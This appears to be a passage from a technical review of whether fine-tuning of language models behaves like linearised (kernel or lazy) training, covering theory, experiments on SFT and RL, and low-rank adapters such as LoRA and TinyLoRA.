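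Wide finite networks can come close to the infinite-width limit. Lee and colleagues proved that, for squared loss and a small enough learning rate, the gap between a network's outputs and those of its linearised model shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. They also trained a wide image classifier and its linearised version on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and the two behaved very similarly. In their experiments, the gap grew with the amount of training data, but widening the network could offset this.

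Chizat and colleagues show that a model does not have to be wide to be lazy. Almost any model becomes lazy if its output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large constant c, because the parameters then need to move only about 1/c as far. For example, we can replace a·b·x with c(ab − 1)x, which is zero at a = b = 1, and train it to output 3 at x = 1. The linear solution overshoots by 75% of the intended change when c = 1, as before, but by only 0.75% when c = 100.

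Neither proof covers the post-training of a real language model, which has finite width, starts from pretrained parameters and has outputs far from zero. But κ can be defined at any starting point, and it suggests a better version of the argument from small changes. A capable starting model is already close to the target on many tasks, so the distance term in κ is small. Whether this makes training lazy depends on how much there is to correct and on the model's gradients and curvature, which pretraining has shaped. A developer might reasonably expect lazy training when adjusting the tone of a model's answers, but not when teaching it an unfamiliar skill. Measurements on language models are needed to determine how closely fine-tuning matches the lazy regime.

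### Feature learning

In the lazy regime, the gradients at the starting model are fixed features, and training only changes how the model combines them. In feature learning, training changes the network's internal activations, and the kernel changes with them.

A small example shows how this affects predictions. Let f(x) = u²x₁ + v²x₂, with u = v = 1 at the start. Suppose we train the model on the single input (2, 1), where its output is 3, towards a target of 10. The linearised model ends with coefficients of 3.8 on x₁ and 2.4 on x₂, while real gradient descent with very small steps ends with 4 and 2. As u grows, the output becomes more sensitive to it, so training increases the coefficient on x₁ more than the starting gradients alone would. Both solutions fit the training example perfectly, so the training loss is the same for both. On the input (0, 1), however, the linearised model gives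 2.4 and the real one gives 2. The output there was 1 before training, so the linear theory overestimates the change by 40%.

*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) proves that, for a large family of infinitely wide networks, if training is stable and changes the output, either the features evolve or the network follows the fixed-kernel rule, but not both. Which one happens depends on how the weights and learning rates scale with width. Finite networks, which the theorem doesn't cover, can fall between the two regimes.

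Their analysis also explains why useful pretraining has to leave the lazy regime. If an infinitely wide network is lazy during pretraining, its features afterwards are essentially those of a random network. Yang and Hu show that when a developer then replaces the output layer and trains on a new task, the pretrained network does no better than a random one, even if all its layers can change. They illustrate this with Word2Vec, an early method for representing words as lists of numbers. In the lazy limit, the representations of American cities and states were essentially random, while in the feature-learning limit the two groups separated. Fine-tuning a pretrained language model works much better than fine-tuning a randomly initialized one, so language model pretraining cannot have been lazy in this sense.

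Laziness also tends to hurt performance when training starts from random weights. Chizat and colleagues compared ordinary image classifiers with versions forced into the lazy regime. On CIFAR-10, one architecture reached 91.0% accuracy with ordinary training and 56.7% with lazy training, and another reached 89.7% and 61.7%. The lazy versions reached only 55% and 61% on their training images, so the gap reflects slow optimisation as well as poor features.

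Some researchers think the contrast has been overstated. Sernau (2024), in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, argues that an infinitely wide lazy network can select useful features from the infinitely many frozen ones it contains. In Sernau's experiments, lazy networks did worse than finite ones even when the finite ones could not learn features, and an infinite-width limit based on an Adam-like optimiser closed the gap. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, find that each neuron's activity changes less and less as a network widens, but that the combined change across a layer does not vanish. These results weaken the claim that lazy networks are always poor learners, but they do not explain how lazy pretraining could produce features that help with later tasks.

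People who train language models have meanwhile been trying to move further from the lazy regime. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, show that some common ways of scaling up a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, make its layers learn only features close to their linearisation. They propose a scaling rule that avoids this in every layer. In models with up to 1.9 billion parameters, it used 11.8% less pretraining compute than a strong existing rule when each model had its best shape, and 34.4% less in models with 179 layers. The new rule also makes it easier to choose good learning rates for deep models, so feature learning may not account for the whole saving.

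A network could still learn features in pretraining and then be lazy in fine-tuning. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, work out what this would look like. The second stage is again kernel regression, but with a kernel that reflects the pretraining data. In their simplest case, a two-layer linear network with unlimited pretraining data, pretraining strengthens the kernel along one direction, the one that mattered for the pretraining task. The test loss after fine-tuning, which is at most 1, simplifies to

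loss = (1 − ν)[1 − ρ² + ρ²/(1 + χν)²]

Here ν < 1 is the number of fine-tuning examples divided by the number of input dimensions, χ is the extra strength of the favoured direction, and ρ is the alignment between the two tasks. With ν = 0.5, a randomly initialised model has a loss of 0.5. Pretraining cuts this to 0.11 when χ = 8 and ρ = 0.9, but doesn't help when ρ = 0.

Advocates of a simple theory of post-training hope for this kind of prediction, although it assumes that the second stage is lazy. Lauditi and colleagues found that when pretraining data were scarce, strong feature learning in pretraining could make the later task harder, and letting the second stage learn features too was often better.

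### Reinforcement learning

Kernel regression uses fixed training examples and targets, but in RL the data change with the model's policy (its probabilities of giving each answer). The gradients at the starting model may still be a good guide to the effect of each step. Jacot and colleagues prove that the kernel of an infinitely wide network stays constant for a broad class of training signals, including ones that depend on another network, as long as the total signal stays bounded. However, their closed-form solution needs a fixed target, which RL with a reward doesn't have.

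The difference matters even if the model is perfectly linear in its parameters. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and its log-odds of doing so are exactly linear in the parameters, with a kernel value of 1. SFT on the correct answer raises the log-odds at a rate of η(1 − p). RL with a reward of 1 for a correct answer raises them at an average rate of ηp(1 − p). The extra factor p appears because the model has to produce the correct answer before training can reinforce it. At p = 0.01, RL is a hundred times slower than SFT. RL speeds up as p rises, then slows down as p approaches 1.

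Chance also plays a larger role. If p = 0.001 and the model generates 100 answers, the chance that at least one is correct is only about 10%. If none is, they all get the same reward, and a method that compares rewards within the batch has nothing to reinforce. Once a correct answer appears, training makes it more likely to appear again. A researcher with the exact kernel could simulate this process and estimate the odds of different outcomes, but two runs from the same starting model might still learn different solutions because different answers came up early.

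## Tests of whether fine-tuning is close to linear

Researchers have tested whether the fine-tuning of language models is close to linear. Some solve the kernel regression problem using the starting model's gradients, then check whether the result performs as well as ordinary fine-tuning. This method forecasts the result of fine-tuning from only the starting model and the training data. Others fine-tune the model normally, put the trained parameters into the linearised model and compare its outputs with those of the fine-tuned model. A third test is to compute the kernel before and after fine-tuning and measure how much it changed.

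These tests can disagree, since kernel regression can succeed even when training was not lazy. In the earlier example, gradient descent took f(x) = a·b·x from a = b = 1 to a = b = 2, and the kernel value at x = 1 quadrupled. Kernel regression predicts the trained function, 4x, exactly, but the linearised model evaluated at the trained parameters gives 3 at x = 1 instead of 4.

### Classification from a few examples

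Malladi and colleagues ran an early test on language models. They built on work by Wei, Hu and Steinhardt, who had found that kernel regression with a pretrained network's gradients came within six percentage points of fine-tuning on several image recognition tasks.

Their definition of kernel behaviour has two parts. The first, linearization, requires each training step to change the output by about as much as the current gradient predicts:

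f(x; θₜ) − f(x; θₜ₋₁) ≈ ⟨∇f(x; θₜ₋₁), θₜ − θₜ₋₁⟩

The second, fixed features, requires the gradient to stay close to its starting value:

∇f(x; θₜ) ≈ ∇f(x; θ₀)

Any smooth network satisfies linearization if the steps are short enough, so the fixed-features condition is harder to meet. If both conditions hold at every step, the changes add up to what the linearized model predicts for the whole run.

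Malladi and colleagues also prove that fine-tuning on a "natural" task shows both parts of kernel behaviour in the infinite-width limit, provided that the model's outputs do not grow without bound as width increases and that training can still change them. Their definition of natural uses g, the rate at which the loss rises with the model's output, to which a gradient step on an example is proportional. A task is natural if g shrinks to zero on every example as the pretrained model becomes infinitely wide. This is their earlier assumption that a wide enough model already solves the task.

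The theorem requires a suitable prompt. To classify a film review, for example, a researcher can append "It was" and a blank, then compare the model's probabilities for "great" and "terrible" there. This turns the task into the kind of text prediction that the model learned in pretraining. The older approach adds a new output layer with random weights. This layer makes large errors at first, however good the pretrained model is, so g does not vanish and the theorem does not apply.

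Nobody can train an infinitely wide model to check whether a task is natural, so Malladi and colleagues suggest comparing g in two pretrained models of different widths. If the task is natural, g should be smaller in the wider model, but passing this check does not prove that the task is natural.

Malladi and colleagues also had to adapt the kernel for Adam. Early in training, Adam's steps depend mainly on the sign of each gradient entry, so the appropriate kernel is ⟨∇f(x), sign(∇f(x′))⟩. This kernel applies only to that early stage. They cite concurrent work by Littwin and Yang, who found that no kernel can describe Adam in general when batches are large.

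The experiments used RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million parameters that fills in blanks in text. The fourteen tasks included judging sentiment, sorting news by topic and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers drew five random training sets with 16 examples per class and five with 64. The table shows average test accuracy on some of the tasks with plain gradient descent.

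| Task | Fine-tuning, 16 per class | Kernel, 16 per class | Fine-tuning, 64 per class | Kernel, 64 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment (SST-2) | 89.0 | 88.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Subjective or objective (Subj) | 88.5 | 88.6 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| Type of question (TREC) | 80.3 | 56.0 | 93.2 | 77.8 |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 59.2 | 53.0 | 68.7 | 60.4 |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 65.7 | 57.8 | 77.3 | 65.5 |

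Malladi and colleagues count a task as solved by the kernel if kernel regression reaches at least 90% of fine-tuning's performance. By this standard the kernel consistently solved twelve of the fourteen tasks, and eight of those twelve also showed kernel behaviour during fine-tuning.

The criteria for kernel behaviour were loose. A run counted as linear if the linearised model recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. It counted as having fixed features if the entries of the kernel changed by less than 200% on average. The model a·b·x would meet both criteria if training raised a·b from 1 to 2.5, because the linearised model recovers 77% of the gain and the kernel value rises by 150%. Malladi and colleagues say they set the thresholds by hand and urge readers to look at the underlying numbers.

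They attribute the failures mostly to bad prompts. The TREC prompt was just a colon, which barely indicates that the model should name the type of question. On some tasks, the gap between the kernel and fine-tuning was only 3 points with a prompt but up to 16 points without one.

The entailment tasks fit this explanation less well. The pretrained model did much better than chance on MNLI and SNLI, yet the kernel could not solve them. On two related tasks, QNLI and RTE, the pretrained model was close to chance, and the kernel often did about as well as fine-tuning. If a good start made training lazy, the kernel should have come closer to fine-tuning on MNLI and SNLI than on QNLI and RTE. Malladi and colleagues do not explain this result.

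More data may also weaken the approximation. On five of the six sentence-pair tasks, the kernel fell further behind fine-tuning when the training set grew from 16 to 64 examples per class. Developers usually fine-tune on far more data. Malladi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only small training sets and one model because the kernel requires so much computation.

### Why the kernel view covers low-rank adapters

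The same paper offers an explanation of why a low-rank adapter can do about as well as full fine-tuning. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, BA, to a weight matrix W. In the version Malladi and colleagues analyse, B starts with random entries and A starts at zero.

Let G be the gradient of the output with respect to W on one input, and G′ the gradient on another. At the start of fine-tuning, the gradient with respect to A is BᵀG, and the gradient with respect to B is zero because A is zero. LoRA's kernel therefore uses ⟨BᵀG, BᵀG′⟩, while full fine-tuning uses ⟨G, G′⟩.

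Multiplying by Bᵀ is a random projection, which turns a long list of numbers into a shorter list of random combinations of them. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that such a projection roughly preserves inner products, up to a constant factor, if the shorter list is long enough. With a high enough rank, LoRA therefore has nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning, and if both are lazy, they learn nearly the same function. The typical error is proportional to one over the square root of the rank, so the argument is weakest for very low ranks.

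This explanation of why LoRA works applies only where full fine-tuning is already lazy, meaning that the model's output changes almost linearly with its parameters. Malladi and colleagues consider the explanation meaningful only for fine-tuning with a prompt and plain gradient descent, so it does not explain LoRA's success on a task such as TREC.

### Forcing the parameters to stay close

To make fine-tuning more linear, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues penalize distance from the starting parameters θ₀ with the term (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, they apply it only where moving further from θ₀ would raise the loss.

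For squared error and a constant λ, they prove that after training for a time t, the gap between the fine-tuned model and a linear model on the training examples is at most

b·(t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ)

Here b depends on the starting error, on λ, and on how steep and how curved the network is near its starting parameters. Without a penalty, the bound grows with the square of t, as in the result of Chizat and colleagues. A penalty eventually slows this growth to linear in t.

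The bound keeps growing partly because the linear model in the comparison trains without the penalty. It continues to fit the data, while the penalised model reaches a balance between fitting the data and keeping the penalty small, so the gap between them would grow even if the network were exactly linear. Even a very strong penalty does not reduce the bound to zero.

The tests of the penalty used RoBERTa-base with LoRA, trained with AdamW (a version of Adam) and cross-entropy loss instead of squared error. The table shows results for SST-2. The output gap is the Euclidean distance between the outputs of the fine-tuned and linearised models.

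| Penalty λ | Distance from start | Output gap | KL divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.292 | 1.712 | 0.320 | 89.3% |
| 10 | 0.336 | 2.303 | 0.433 | 91.2% |
| 1 | 0.520 | 3.217 | 0.545 | 92.8% |
| 0.1 | 1.589 | 3.397 | 0.578 | 92.4% |
| 0 | 2.519 | 2.791 | 0.540 | 91.6% |

Strong penalties brought the model closer to linear, but a stronger penalty did not always bring it closer than a weaker one or none. The run with no penalty moved almost five times as far from the start as the run with λ = 1, but ended slightly closer to its linearised version. Distance from the start was therefore a poor guide to linearity, even within one model and one task.

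The approximation was also fairly rough. A KL of 0.54 is about the divergence between a 50/50 guess and 90/10 odds. The strongest penalty reduced it to 0.32 but lowered accuracy by about two points compared with no penalty. The approximation was closer on CoLA, where the task is to judge whether sentences are grammatical. A penalty of 10 reduced the KL from 0.210 to 0.138 with almost no effect on accuracy, while a penalty of 50 lowered accuracy by five points.

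A developer who wants more predictable fine-tuning might use such a penalty, since a moderate one reduces performance only slightly on these tasks. But the experiment cannot show that ordinary fine-tuning is lazy, because the penalty itself makes fine-tuning lazier.

The same caution applies to good results from models that are linear by construction. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues cite *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023), in which Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard found that linearised models outperformed their ordinary, nonlinear counterparts. This difference in performance means the ordinary models were not behaving like the linearised ones.

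### Predicting performance from the kernel

If fine-tuning is roughly linear, the starting kernel should also help predict how well fine-tuning will go. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tested this with the kernel's condition number, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. A high ratio means the model learns some patterns much more slowly than others. They computed the ratio from just 32 training examples, after adding 0.0001 to each eigenvalue to avoid dividing by a number close to zero.

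Across four datasets, accuracy was higher when the kernel's condition number was lower. With the same weights trained each time, the condition number was 2,320 and the accuracy 73.3% for CoLA, 451 and 83.6% for SST-2, 39 and 88.2% for Yelp reviews, and 9.6 and 89.5% for IMDb film reviews. This is encouraging, but four datasets are few, and they differ in many ways besides their kernels.

Developers more often need to choose between settings for one dataset, such as which layers to train. The condition number ranked four such choices in the right order on SST-2, but it failed on the other three datasets. On IMDb, for example, the choice with by far the lowest condition number tied for the worst accuracy.

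The failures are weak evidence against the kernel, because there was little difference to predict. The best and worst choices differed by 0.07 points on IMDb, 0.04 on Yelp and 0.29 on CoLA. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also argue that condition numbers are comparable only when the number and type of trained parameters stay the same, which was not the case across all four choices. Their results still give developers little reason to choose layers this way.

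### Kernel changes in larger models

Computing the exact kernel of a model with billions of parameters takes a lot of compute, so tests on larger models use approximations. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes the gradient of the sum of the model's outputs instead of computing a separate gradient for each output. On four models, the approximate kernel ranked pairs of examples in nearly the same order as the standard kernel, with rank correlations above 0.95.

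They measured how far the kernel changed direction during fine-tuning. If K₀ is the table of kernel values at the start and Kₜ the table later on, the measure is

cosine = ⟨Kₜ, K₀⟩ / (‖Kₜ‖·‖K₀‖)

which equals 1 if every kernel value has changed by the same factor. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with LoRA on financial, medical, legal and psychological tasks for ten epochs, or passes through the data. The cosine stayed above 0.99 in most cases, and no average over three runs fell below 0.978.

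LoRA was not responsible for this stability. Further tests on the financial task included full fine-tuning, another method that trains few parameters, and two more models. The lowest cosine with full fine-tuning was 0.985. In one LoRA run, Llama's cosine fell to 0.959 after one epoch but returned to 0.999 after the second. In another experiment, the cosine stayed near 0.998 or higher for fifty epochs at reasonable learning rates, but training diverged at ten times the highest of these rates.

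These numbers are weaker evidence of laziness than they seem, because cosine ignores changes in the kernel's size. In the model a·b·x, for example, the kernel is (a² + b²)xx′. Training can change only the factor a² + b², so the cosine between the kernels before and after training is always exactly 1, even when the kernel value has quadrupled.

Wang and colleagues accept such changes because they prove that if the cosine stays at or above 1 − ε, training behaves as though it used the starting kernel at a varying speed, plus an error term. For example, doubling the whole kernel only makes training twice as fast. This is why kernel regression correctly predicted the final function in the toy example.

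The bound on the error term is √(2ε)/(1 − ε) times the product of the learning rate, the size of the starting kernel and the size of the loss gradient. With a cosine of 0.99, the first factor is 0.14. This 14% is relative to the kernel's overall size, most of which can come from a single pattern, so the error can be large compared with the rest of the kernel.

Suppose a kernel has two patterns with strengths of 100 and 1, and fine-tuning raises the weaker strength to 5. The model now learns the weaker pattern five times as fast, but the cosine between the kernels before and after fine-tuning is still 0.999. If almost all the examples share the strong pattern and the weak one separates honest from dishonest answers, the cosine would barely reflect the important change.

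Real kernels seem to have a few dominant patterns. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (Kowsher and Chen, 2026) studied kernels for individual token positions in three language models. In the main measurements, the eigenvalues added up to only 1.5 to 5.2 times the largest.

Kowsher and Chen checked how far fine-tuning departed from a linear approximation while developing a way to save memory by sending training gradients through only some of the tokens. Fine-tuning LLaMA-3-8B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, changed each group of weights by about 1% or less on average, relative to its starting norm. They point out that this is only indirect evidence that fine-tuning is close to linear, because small weight changes can still rotate the kernel.

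They then measured the cosine between kernels before and after fine-tuning through 100 token positions. It ranged from 0.955 to 0.990 on BoolQ, depending on the layer and position, and from 0.92 to 0.97 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Almost all the change on ARC-Challenge happened in the first epoch. Over the next three, the cosine changed by an average of 0.0015.

Kowsher and Chen's kernel appears to compare the model's internal activations on two inputs, rather than its parameter gradients. Such a kernel describes how a new output layer would learn if the rest of the network were frozen. High similarity therefore shows that the model's internal representations stayed fairly stable, but not that all its gradients did. Kowsher and Chen say their results do not establish exact laziness, and they use the theory to guide the design of their method.

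If a kernel shifts early in training and then settles, a linear approximation built after the first epoch might work better than one built at the start. A developer would have to train for that epoch before making the forecast, and the forecast would not cover it.

Wang and colleagues used the starting kernel to select training data, a task that does not require great precision. They had 1,000 training examples in a specialised field, such as law, and wanted to add 9,000 useful ones from a general collection of 1.8 million. They first chose candidates whose internal representations resembled those of the specialised examples, then kept the ones with the highest average kernel value. Llama3-8B-Instruct averaged 68.7% on eight tests after training on the specialised examples alone and 76.6% with the added data.

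Much of this gain did not depend on the kernel. Compared with simply choosing the most similar examples, the kernel step raised accuracy on a contract-reading test from 64.6% to 70.6%, but it added only 0.4 to 2.2 points on the other three tests where the two methods were compared. So the starting gradients help identify useful training data, though ranking examples is easier than predicting what a model will do after training on them.

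### Reinforcement learning and long reasoning

The tests above all used SFT, mostly with short answers. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested models that reason at length before answering. They inserted the trained parameters of publicly released models into the linearised version of each starting model, then measured the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the real and linearised models.

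| Starting model | Trained model | Training | KL from linearised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT | 12.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B | RL on maths | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepCoder-1.5B | RL on code | 0.125 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | SFT | 17.95 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GT-Qwen3-8B-Base | RL on maths | 0.042 |
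| Qwen3-4B | Polaris-4B | RL on maths | 0.052 |

The linear approximation was useless for both SFT models and apparently very good for all four RL models. At a KL of 12.73, the linearised model typically underestimates the probability of a token chosen by the real model by a factor of more than 300,000. At a KL of 0.06, the underestimate is typically about 6%.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that the models' internal activations changed much less under RL than under SFT. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, they computed kernel values for 256 examples, using gradients from the MLP layers (the parts of a transformer that process each token position separately). The relative changes in these values clustered tightly around zero after RL but were spread much more widely after SFT. Unlike the cosine measure, this test would detect a kernel that had doubled in size.

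The KL results suggest that each RL model stayed in a region where the starting model's gradients were still accurate. They do not show that a researcher could have predicted the RL models in advance, because the linearised model used parameters that RL had already found. To forecast the run, a researcher would also have to predict which parameters RL would reach.

A simpler explanation for part of the result could be that RL changed the models' next-token probabilities so little that almost any approximation would have looked good. If the KL between DeepScaleR and its own starting model were also 0.06, assuming that training changed nothing would be just as accurate as the linear approximation. Nguyen and colleagues compare RL with SFT but do not compare their figures with this baseline. The kernel test suggests that small changes do not fully explain the result, although the kernel would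 also barely change if the model had barely changed.

The comparison between SFT and RL is not a fair test of the algorithms, because the public models also differ in training data, training length and how much they had to learn. For the kernel test, Nguyen and colleagues describe the RL run, which used 7,500 maths problems and a very low learning rate, but not the SFT run. If the SFT run was longer or used a higher learning rate, that alone could explain its larger kernel changes. Nguyen and colleagues also ran each configuration only once.

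Changing few parameters is evidently not enough to make training linear. Klear-Reasoner's training left 69.5% of its stored parameters unchanged, a larger share than for either DeepScaleR or DeepCoder, yet its linear approximation failed completely.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that laziness explains why RL improves models mostly on problems they can already solve. They illustrate this with a small classifier of handwritten digits. They pretrained it on data in which some digits were rare, then used RL to reward correct labels. For each set of labels y, they measured how well the starting kernel K matched them:

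alignment = yᵀKy / (‖K‖·‖y‖²)

High alignment means the labels follow patterns the kernel already represents strongly, so a lazy model can learn them quickly. When the pretraining data were more skewed, alignment with the rare digits was lower and the model took longer to learn them during RL. Alignment can be computed before RL begins, so it provides the kind of forecast a linear theory should offer.

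The explanation is harder to test in language models. Training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct only on hard maths problems produced little improvement on them, but this is weak evidence about laziness. As the earlier log-odds example showed, RL is slow on problems that the model rarely solves, even when the kernel is well matched to the task.

Longer runs are more informative. When Nguyen and colleagues extended training on the hard problems from 512 to 2,048 steps, the linear approximation began to break down as the model learned to solve more of the problems it had been unable to solve before RL. Its accuracy on easy problems fell.

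### Which kinds of fine-tuning look linear

How close fine-tuning is to linear seems to depend more on how much new behaviour training has to produce than on whether the developer uses SFT or RL. SFT looks nearly linear when a well-prompted model learns to label sentiment from a few dozen examples, but far from linear when it turns a base model into one that reasons at length. RL looks close to linear in ordinary runs on maths and code, but less so when it continues for a long time on problems the model could not solve.

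Training settings also affect how close fine-tuning is to linear. On AG News, a task of sorting news by topic, Malladi and colleagues found that kernel regression performed about as well as fine-tuning, but fine-tuning with Adam did not show kernel behaviour. This means a task can have a good linear solution that ordinary training does not follow. They suggest that a very low learning rate would have solved the task almost linearly, while the learning rate that gave the best accuracy took the model along a more complicated path.

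When post-training has several stages, the argument from small changes can hold for one stage and fail for another. DeepScaleR is close to linear around the model from which its RL began, but the SFT stage that produced that model was far from linear. A theory built from the pretrained model's gradients would therefore fail before RL started. A developer could compute new gradients after SFT and build a linear theory of the RL stage, but that theory would not explain what the model learned during SFT.

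Researchers could make a better comparison by training the same starting model with SFT and with RL until both runs had moved equally far from it in KL, then measuring how linear each run was. If they were equally linear, RL's apparent advantage would come from changing the model less. If RL were still more linear, the cause might be something in the algorithm itself, such as its use of the model's own answers.

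## Low-rank adapters and how few parameters an update needs

Developers can also keep an update small by letting training change only a few numbers. If fine-tuning still works under this limit, the update adds little information to the starting model. Learning theory has guarantees for this case that do not require training to be close to linear.

### Intrinsic dimension

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how few numbers fine-tuning needs. They wrote the model's parameters as

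θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ is the starting model, z is a list of d trainable numbers, and P is a fixed random matrix that spreads each of those numbers across all the parameters. Training changes only z, which starts at zero. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d that reaches 90% of the score from full fine-tuning.

RoBERTa-Large, which has 355 million parameters, needed 207 trained numbers to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases and 774 to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. The smaller and older BERT-Base needed 1,608 and 8,030 for the same tasks. Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and found that the intrinsic dimension of six tasks fell steadily during pretraining, although pretraining never used those tasks. Across a range of published models, larger ones tended to need fewer numbers.

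The restricted version can meet the 90% threshold with less than 90% of full fine-tuning's improvement over guessing. Suppose full fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy on a balanced two-way task, where guessing gets 50%. The restricted version then has to reach only 76.5%, which is about three quarters of the improvement.

Restricting the number of trained parameters can increase the norm of the update, so a low intrinsic dimension does not mean that the parameters move only a short distance. Suppose a task requires only that the parameters satisfy one linear equation. Almost any set of 200 random directions contains a solution, but in a model of RoBERTa-Large's size, the nearest solution along those directions is typically about 1,300 times as far from the start as the nearest solution overall. The random directions barely overlap with the useful one, so the parameters must move a long way along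 them.

### Low-rank adapters

*LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adapters, which are now the most common way to fine-tune with few parameters. In symbols, an adapter of rank r replaces a frozen weight matrix W with

W′ = W + BA

and training changes only the thin matrices B and A. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 16, they contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% as many as W. Most implementations also multiply BA by a constant α/r.

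The intrinsic-dimension experiments used random, fixed directions, whereas an adapter learns its directions during training. This makes the adapter more flexible but also less linear. The product BA behaves like the toy model a·b·x, in which the effect of changing one factor depends on the value of the other.

The success of adapters does not show that unrestricted training produces low-rank updates. As Shenfeld and colleagues found, its updates can have full rank.

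### When adapters match full fine-tuning

*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, compares adapters of rank 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. Each method used its own best learning rate, which was about ten times higher for adapters.

In SFT on instruction-following and reasoning data, high-rank adapters learned at almost the same rate as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters kept up at first but then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. Thinking Machines concludes that an adapter can match full fine-tuning if it has more capacity than the data require and developers apply it to all layers, especially the MLP layers, which contain most of the parameters. Adapters on only the attention layers did worse, even with the same number of trained parameters. Thinking Machines suggests that the kernel explanation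 of LoRA may account for this, because the layers with the most parameters usually contribute most to the kernel.

Large batches also hurt adapters more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank did not help. Thinking Machines attributes this to writing the update as a product of two matrices, BA, which changes the path that training takes. So two methods can both have ample capacity for a task and still learn it differently.

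RL needed much less capacity, and even rank-one adapters matched full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of maths problems. Thinking Machines had expected this because a right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit of information per answer. Training on about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each therefore provides at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-one adapter for this model has about three million parameters, far more than it needs to store that much information.

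The argument uses the form of the RL update, which multiplies the gradient of an answer's log-probability by a number that depends on the reward. The model and its sampled answer determine the gradient, so only the multiplier carries new information about what the task rewards. A right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit per answer. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, the reward provides about 0.08 bits per answer on average, and if it never solves the problem, the reward provides none.

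This limit applies only to information about the reward. The sampled answers also contain a lot of random detail, which changes the parameters too. An unrestricted RL update can therefore be far more complicated than the reward information requires.

Other results suggest that RL works well with adapters. *Tina* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2025) used adapters to train a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and got results competitive with full RL training from the same starting model. Reproducing the best *Tina* model cost about $9. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites a result in which adapters matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning for RL from human feedback on LLaMA-7B.

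### Differences behind equal scores

Two updates can give a model the same score on the fine-tuning task but affect its other abilities differently. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) looked for such differences in RoBERTa-base and several LLaMA models. They compared each weight matrix's singular vectors (its input and output patterns) before and after training.

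Full fine-tuning slightly adjusted the patterns in the original matrix, while adapters often added strong new patterns unlike any of them. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these new patterns intruder dimensions. An intruder dimension is a singular vector of the trained matrix whose cosine similarity with every original singular vector is below some threshold. Such a vector can exist even though the original vectors span the whole space. In 4,096 dimensions, for example, a vector spread evenly across all the original ones has a cosine similarity of only 1/64 with each.

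LLaMA2-7B had intruder dimensions after training with adapters of rank up to 256, but not after training on maths with an adapter of rank 2,048. The number of intruder dimensions also depended on training settings such as the learning rate and α. Some settings gave the same score on the fine-tuning task but very different amounts of forgetting.

In one set of RoBERTa runs, the number of intruder dimensions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting, measured as loss on a sample of the pretraining data. The number of intruder dimensions had no significant correlation with accuracy on the new task. In LLaMA2-7B, the correlation with forgetting was weaker, at 0.59.

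To test whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the strongest one in each weight matrix after training. In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on maths, reducing these dimensions to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening original patterns of similar strength increased forgetting. This is good evidence that the intruder dimensions caused some of the forgetting, and that the new task did not require them at full strength.

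Intruder dimensions do not explain all forgetting. After training on a single task, models trained with adapters usually forgot less than fully fine-tuned models, even though full fine-tuning produced almost no intruder dimensions. But when the researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, each task added more intruder dimensions to the adapter models, and they lost their earlier abilities faster than the fully fine-tuned models did.

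These results are compatible with those of Thinking Machines, which compared how well models learned their training tasks and did on related tests. But the results limit what we can conclude from such comparisons. If both methods were lazy and had the same kernel, they would learn the same function and forget the same things. The differences in forgetting show that at least one condition failed in these runs. A developer who checks only the score on the fine-tuning task would miss those differences.

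### Learning with thirteen parameters

An ordinary adapter for a large model has millions of parameters even at rank one. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced TinyLoRA, which can train as few as one. It changes a weight matrix W as follows:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the strongest patterns in W, and in the main experiments TinyLoRA keeps only the top two. Each P is a small, fixed random matrix that mixes these patterns. Training changes only the coefficients v₁ to vᵤ, which many weight matrices can share.

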